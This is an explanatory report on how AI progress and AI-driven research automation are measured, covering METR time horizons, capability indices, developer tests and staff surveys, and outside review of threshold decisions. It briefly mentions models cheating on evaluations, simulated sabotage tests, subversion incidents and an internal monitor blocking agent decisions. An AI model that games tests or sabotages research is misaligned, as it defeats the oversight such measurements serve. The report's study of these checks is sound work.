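The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, and a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

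### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
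| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The first five rows predate it, but the figure for Opus 4.6, from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), includes it. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut amounts to less than six weeks of progress.

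METR's next attempt, with GPT-5.6 Sol in June, produced estimates from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. On 20 November it published a new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

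### Why the doubling times differ

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other estimates range down to three months, mainly because they start from later models:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth in a year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
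| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't rerun the oldest models on the larger suite, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates a doubling time of three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

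Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of starting date. If Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours had grown at the three rates in the table, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of 19, 37 or 93 hours.

The growth trend in time horizons is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. For example, an error that makes every task seem twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, both of which METR's method ignores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could more than double or halve them. The growth rate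 would change if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

A more serious problem is that doubling a task's length doesn't always make it equally harder for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement.

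The best models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Some of the fast growth measured from 2024 may therefore be due to the tasks rather than the models. The 89-day figure in particular is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Why the method reached its ceiling

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 16 hours. The larger suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times.

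In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that by February 2026 Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With only five tasks left unsolved, a few lucky runs or one wrong estimate of a task's length can move the upper end of the interval around the model's time horizon by many hours. The upper end was 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

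Adding longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes nearly two months of skilled work, and many attempts may fail. METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement, with the agent being better value below that budget and the person above it. The first test was to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement on this task, and six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The test measures the amount of improvement instead of scoring a pass or fail, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks in the same way, but its estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

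### What success half the time leaves out

A long 50% horizon may have little practical value, because a model that fails half the tasks of that length isn't dependable. Opus 4.5, for example, set a record for its 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

METR's answer is partly that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Opus 4.5's curve, for example, would put its 99% horizon at seven seconds. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect model can't reach 99% if one task in fifty is impossible. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success levels to do the same.

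The 80% horizon recovered on METR's own tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview. But he argues that real research is much harder for models than METR's clean, self-contained tasks, and estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes on work inside Google and 16 minutes on work inside OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times too high for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too high for Google's.

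OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
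| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to two points is uncertain, especially for the 80% values, which lie far outside the measured range. The result is close to Naam's estimate for OpenAI, even though he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and tool failures. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If these estimates are right, METR's expectation that horizons at different levels grow together doesn't hold for this kind of work, and a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should measure reliability separately.

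### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A time horizon needs one suite of tasks with human times, and somebody has to run every model on it. The ECI uses ordinary benchmark scores that already exist. Its difficulty is that few models have taken the same tests. A score of 70% on an easy benchmark may show less ability than 30% on a hard one, so Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

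Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Test designers use similar formulas to compare students who took different exams.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with *α* = 1. Model A took both, model B took only the easy one, and model C took only the hard one:

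| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| B | 50% | Predicted: 12% | 0 |
| C | Predicted: 95% | 73% | 3 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. Model A's 88% then corresponds to a capability of 2, because 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is 0.88. Since A scored 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. Model C's 73% puts it one unit above the hard benchmark, at 3, and B is at 0. B and C are therefore three units apart, although they were not tested on the same benchmark.

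The comparison between B and C depends entirely on A. If a poor harness had lowered A's score on the hard benchmark and the proper score was 73%, the benchmark's difficulty would fall to 1 and C's capability to 2. The real index has many linking models and benchmarks, so one bad score does less harm, but the extra links don't help if the same problem affects many scores at once.

Saturated benchmarks contribute little to an index. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, and a single faulty task in a hundred could hide that gain. An index therefore needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks, just as METR needs long tasks.

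Researchers also use the ECI to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers and research organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most capable models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship continues beyond the range where anyone has reliable horizon measurements, so it doesn't independently confirm that the horizon keeps growing.

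### The developers' own measures of progress

Anthropic maintains an internal version, the AECI, which can include unreleased models. The company looks for acceleration by comparing the slope of the index before and after a chosen date. By the rule of thumb for horizons, a rise of 15 points a year would mean that task length grows eightfold each year, and a rise of 30 points a year would mean that it grows 64-fold.

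Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the ratio at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz recounts, and the estimates rose during the autumn of 2026 to 1.7 and then, with unreleased models, to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also considered other evidence, put the factor since October 2025 at roughly two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range extends from a modest improvement to far above Anthropic's threshold of two.

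OpenAI has proposed a different common measure, the perplexity of a base model, meaning a model before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text it hadn't seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. The measure has no ceiling of the kind that exams have, and no model can cheat on it by deceiving a grader.

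Perplexity misses a great deal, however. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, so most of that progress must have come from later training, including training to reason. Perplexity has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still. Companies' figures are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text was small.

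### What a bend in the line can show

A steeper line is evidence that a developer's models are improving faster on the kinds of tests in the index. With only a year of data, though, a lasting change of pace is hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year and one exceptional model adds another 8. The index would rise by 20 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual pace, even if progress before and after the jump was no faster than usual.

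Anthropic's public models fit this description fairly well, with a jump at Mythos and otherwise little change. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on three unreleased models, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Leaving these models out would hide the most recent progress, but outsiders can't test them. The next few releases will show better than any reanalysis whether the new slope holds.

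A company's line can also steepen because the company is catching up with the best models. Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from this. To measure general AI progress, a safety team needs to look at the best model from any company at each date, as well as its own models.

The bend doesn't show what caused it either. Progress on the ECI had already roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, which links the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power as the main explanation for the recent bend and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Davidson (2026) thinks,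 in *Updates from METR report*, that AI accounts for most of it but that some came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

METR's explanation is the best informed, since its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff, but readers can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

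There is also a dispute about whether the scores on the vertical axis can show how fast capability is growing. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. A small increase in score may reflect a large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse. If so, "twice as fast" has no clear meaning, because stretching one part of the scale can change whether the trend looks straight or curved.

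Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem in time horizons. The gaps between models on the ECI depend on the assumed shape of its curve, and another shape could change them without changing the ranking. The objection is weaker if the trend changes slope at the same date on different scales. A team can check this by plotting time horizons, an index and a measure of real work side by side. It can also test whether the ratio of slopes stays near two when it changes the starting date, drops one benchmark at a time or leaves out the newest model.

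## Measuring how much AI research a model can do

Developers can't tell from a trend in test scores how much of the progress comes from AI's help with research and how much comes from extra staff or computing power. The thresholds for AI research depend on this difference, so developers also try to measure AI's help directly.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Most coding is part of designing experiments, so coding and automation scores cover only some of the work. A safety team needs to know which parts a model can do and how much that speeds up the research as a whole.

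### Tasks with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

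Opus 4 fell short of that human result, which was some evidence that it couldn't do a day's skilled work of this kind. Mythos Preview exceeded the result 13-fold, so the task can no longer help rule out that ability. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

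This task is part of an internal suite of research problems, which also includes writing fast code for chips and training a simulated robot. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, its models had saturated most of the automated tests.

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, tests people and AI agents on the same machine learning tasks. An agent gets partly written code, a limited amount of computing power and a goal, such as making a program faster. It can change the code and measure the result as often as its budget allows. In METR's first results, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but the reversal is still a good reason to test with more than one time limit, because a tester who stopped at two hours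 would have concluded that the agents were better researchers.

Amazon uses RE-Bench as a release test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model stayed within Amazon's safety thresholds and that METR reviewed the work on automated research. Amazon's threshold for automated research is the full automation of frontier AI development, so a model that struggles with short engineering tasks is well below it.

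OpenAI used five tests to judge GPT-6 Astra's capacity for self-improvement:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Performance on the bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations, for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one processor | Share of the baseline training time saved |
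| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open-source model on a given benchmark within five hours | Share of the gap to a reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power |

The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. Experienced OpenAI researchers took hours or days to solve each bug. Debugging requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects it to be an early sign of research ability. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, below the score that OpenAI treats as an indication of its High level. With so few tasks, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 13 points, so a model that scores slightly below the threshold could easily belong above it. The test also includes only bugs that people had already solved.

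On the NanoGPT test, large speed gains near the top of the scale add few points. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training takes 27.62% of the original time and is 3.6 times as fast. Doubling the speed from 5 to 10 times the original would raise the score only from 80% to 90%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that a small training run doesn't show whether a model could design and operate a frontier-scale one.

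PostTrainBench Lite has a different kind of ceiling, because an agent's score stops rising once its version of the model matches the reference model. If the original model scores 20% on the benchmark, the reference model scores 60% and the agent's version scores 50%, the agent has closed 75% of the gap. But agents whose versions scored 60% and 80% would both get 100%.

OpenAI had already replaced two older tests, one because models were nearing the maximum score and the other because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

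### Asking the staff

When Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold of an entry-level researcher, the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools and a better harness. All 16 said no. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

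The verdict rested mainly on the first question, so several yes answers would have removed its main support. But the survey could easily have missed a minority view. If one in ten similar employees would have said yes, a sample of 16 would contain none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). A larger sample wouldn't help if the staff all had the same mistaken idea of what the model could do with better tools.

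People who work with a model every day notice things that tests miss, such as whether it loses track of a project after a few days, but they work for the company whose release depends on the answer. Asking whether a model could replace a researcher also misses help that falls short of replacement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that AI research could accelerate substantially before anyone fully automates it.

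In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Without that limit, people might have counted extra work they would never have done by hand. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

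### Timing developers with and without AI

A trial can check such estimates. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed the cut had been 20%.

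So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. A survey of these developers would have found a productivity gain even though AI had slowed them down. The result doesn't show how useful the models of late 2026 are, but it is a strong reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, including the fourfold gain estimated at Anthropic.

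In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up that used newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no change.

The follow-up also had a selection problem that will get worse. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so its estimates of the speedup may be too low. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but considered the data too weak to say by how much.

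These trials concern open-source software. A similar experiment inside an AI company would be more relevant to the thresholds, but it would be disruptive, since the company would have to stop some of its researchers from using AI on some of their work.

### Records of real work

Companies can also study the work their models already do. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code regardless of quality.

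In September the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the index rates AI's part in research and engineering work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

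Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so collaboration accounted for at least 64%. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give AI too much credit if the documents describe an agent's finished work in detail but barely mention the hours a person spent correcting it.

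The index can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose people lead all 100 units of a company's work, and its agents then take on 35 new units that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, but it hasn't replaced 26% of the company's researchers, because people still lead the original 100 units. A company can still gain a lot from such work. Some of Claude's work is of this kind. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

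Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These outsiders may be able to check the figures.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

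This definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. By October, OpenAI's agents were succeeding on 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. When the company announced the intern, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, the agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without human intervention. A human intern with that record would need a lot of supervision, although an agent can make many attempts at once.

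OpenAI also reported how much work its agents were doing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company delegates to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing and divide it into limited tasks. The intern claim therefore supports the view that AI does a large amount of research labor, but it is weak evidence that AI can do research independently.

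### Open-ended research

Research without a fixed goal tests independence better, but it is harder to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions connected with the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

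Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. People who have studied a question may prefer their own way of answering it, but they are also well placed to notice when an answer fails to address it. The agents could clearly build and run experiments, so something other than engineering held them back.

Anthropic got a much better result on a problem with a numerical goal. It asked agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two limits had been 60% and 80%, the researchers would have reached about 64.6% and the agents about 79.4%.

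The agents came up with their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-size models. The agents also worked for many more hours than the two researchers. The two studies' results are compatible if agents are good at improving a score but poor at judging which results matter.

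Anthropic has tried to test this judgment separately. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated Opus 4.5's proposal above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

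These were moments when the researcher had done poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the grader preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also does no better than 20% on strong choices, its proposals would win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on one measure, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the people it works with.

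### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to coding. If AI makes coding five times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to 8. The other 60 hours remain, so the project takes 68 hours and the whole is 1.47 times as fast (100 / 68). This relationship is known as Amdahl's law. If *f* is the share of the time that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, then

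Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Five times as fast | 50 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

If coding is 40% of the work on a project, even instant coding can't make the project more than 1.67 times as fast. Raising the coding speedup from fivefold to 50-fold makes the whole project only about 12% faster. Extending AI's help to more of the work matters much more, so a safety team should pay attention when models start to choose experiments or interpret results.

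The formula also helps in judging the survey at Anthropic. To produce four times as much, a researcher would have to finish the 100-hour project in 25 hours. If AI made each task it helped with five times as fast, it would have to help with about 94% of the work. Even if those tasks took no time, they would have to make up 75% of the work. The fourfold estimate is possible only if AI helps with far more than coding.

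The calculation assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. But more code can mean more reviewing, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If faster coding in the example added 10 hours of review, the project would take 78 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.28. The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another, but a researcher who used to write code while waiting for an experiment to finish may save no time.

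Other assumptions could make the result too low. The calculation assumes the project stays the same, but when code is quick to write, people may run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week choosing one, and they may learn more that way. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from this kind of incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. In its view, AI can speed up progress a great deal even if people keep making the important choices.

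Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up researchers doesn't show how much it speeds up AI progress, because experiments need computing power as well as labor. If AI lets a team prepare twice as many experiments but the company has the chips to run only 30% more, the rest have to wait. A company near Anthropic's doubling condition therefore can't determine whether it meets the condition just by measuring whether its staff work twice as fast.

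### Fourteen metrics for companies and outsiders

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together because none is reliable alone. The metrics cover how far automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Source | Metric | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | What models could do |
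| Experiments | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results |
| Experiments | Simulated sabotage | How much of it the company's oversight catches |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How closely people need to watch the models |
| Experiments | Compute efficiency | How much less computing power the same performance takes each year |
| Surveys | Staff views of AI use and productivity | Differences between tasks and teams |
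| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's influence on research plans, training runs and releases |
| Daily operations | Researchers' use of time | Which activities AI has taken over |
| Daily operations | Defects in AI-produced work | How many errors get through at each level of oversight |
| Daily operations | Subversion incidents | Real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehavior |
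| Organization | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether the company needs fewer people |
| Organization | Distribution of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running models internally |
| Organization | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor |
| Organization | Lists of AI permissions | What models may do without human approval |

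Two of these would make the speed-up calculation much more useful. Records of researchers' time would replace the assumed 40% with a measured share and show whether researchers spend the hours they save on coding doing review instead. Experiments with mixed teams could show how much faster each activity becomes. Such experiments are costly, though, and time-tracking software raises privacy concerns.

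Several of the others are easy to misread. Computing's share of a research budget could rise because chips have become more expensive, and a company may keep hiring even as AI does more of the work. Companies are likely to use good test scores in marketing and may not publish weak ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry.

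Anthropic already publishes some related data. In August 2026 it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The blocked decisions can include false alarms and leave out anything the monitor missed, so their total isn't a count of subversion incidents.

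Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI helps with safety research and how much it helps make models more capable. The simplest way to start would be to report separate test scores and survey results for each. During one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety work. For the part used for AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. The estimates also don't measure how useful the models were for safety. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matching capabilities tasks, a difference that a single score for AI research would have hidden.

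## Judging whether a threshold is crossed, and outside review

Even with all these metrics, a company may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to weigh the evidence. At the large developers, the people who do this usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders have begun to review their judgments, though often after the release.

### Who decides

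Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a threshold is crossed, and they see a lot of evidence that the public doesn't. The company's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of faster research, but gave readers only summaries of these. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, can request an outside review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August edition of the company's report. METR still reviewed one section of that edition.

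Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

### Crossed, ruled out, or treated as crossed

To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a team needs evidence of the ability itself. For OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, it is enough to see the model either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

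It is harder to show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold than to show that it has, because a low score may only mean that testers failed to elicit the model's full ability. A team that can't rule out a crossing can treat the model as having crossed the threshold without claiming proof. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement.

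In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities met the Critical level. Within a month, by early September, it had determined that they did.

The default matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The model gets no safeguards if the company adds them only after proof, but all of them if the company adds them unless it can rule out a crossing. A verdict of "not crossed" can therefore mean either that the company has good evidence that the model lacks the ability, or only that nobody has demonstrated the ability yet.

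### Claude Opus 4.6: not crossed, according to a staff survey

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It reported that none of them thought the model did.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 employees had at first chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate count would be 15 employees who thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, four of them only after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

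The follow-ups may have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. An employee may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than to select it on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. If the five had kept to their first answers, Anthropic could hardly have claimed to have ruled out the threshold.

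METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the model had a 40% chance of meeting the threshold, they would all have chosen this option, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous no. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR thought the survey's wording might also lead employees to understate what the model could do. The survey began by telling them that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question was labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge how much better a model would perform with improved tools, especially if they had spent little time with the model.

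### What METR accepted and what it didn't

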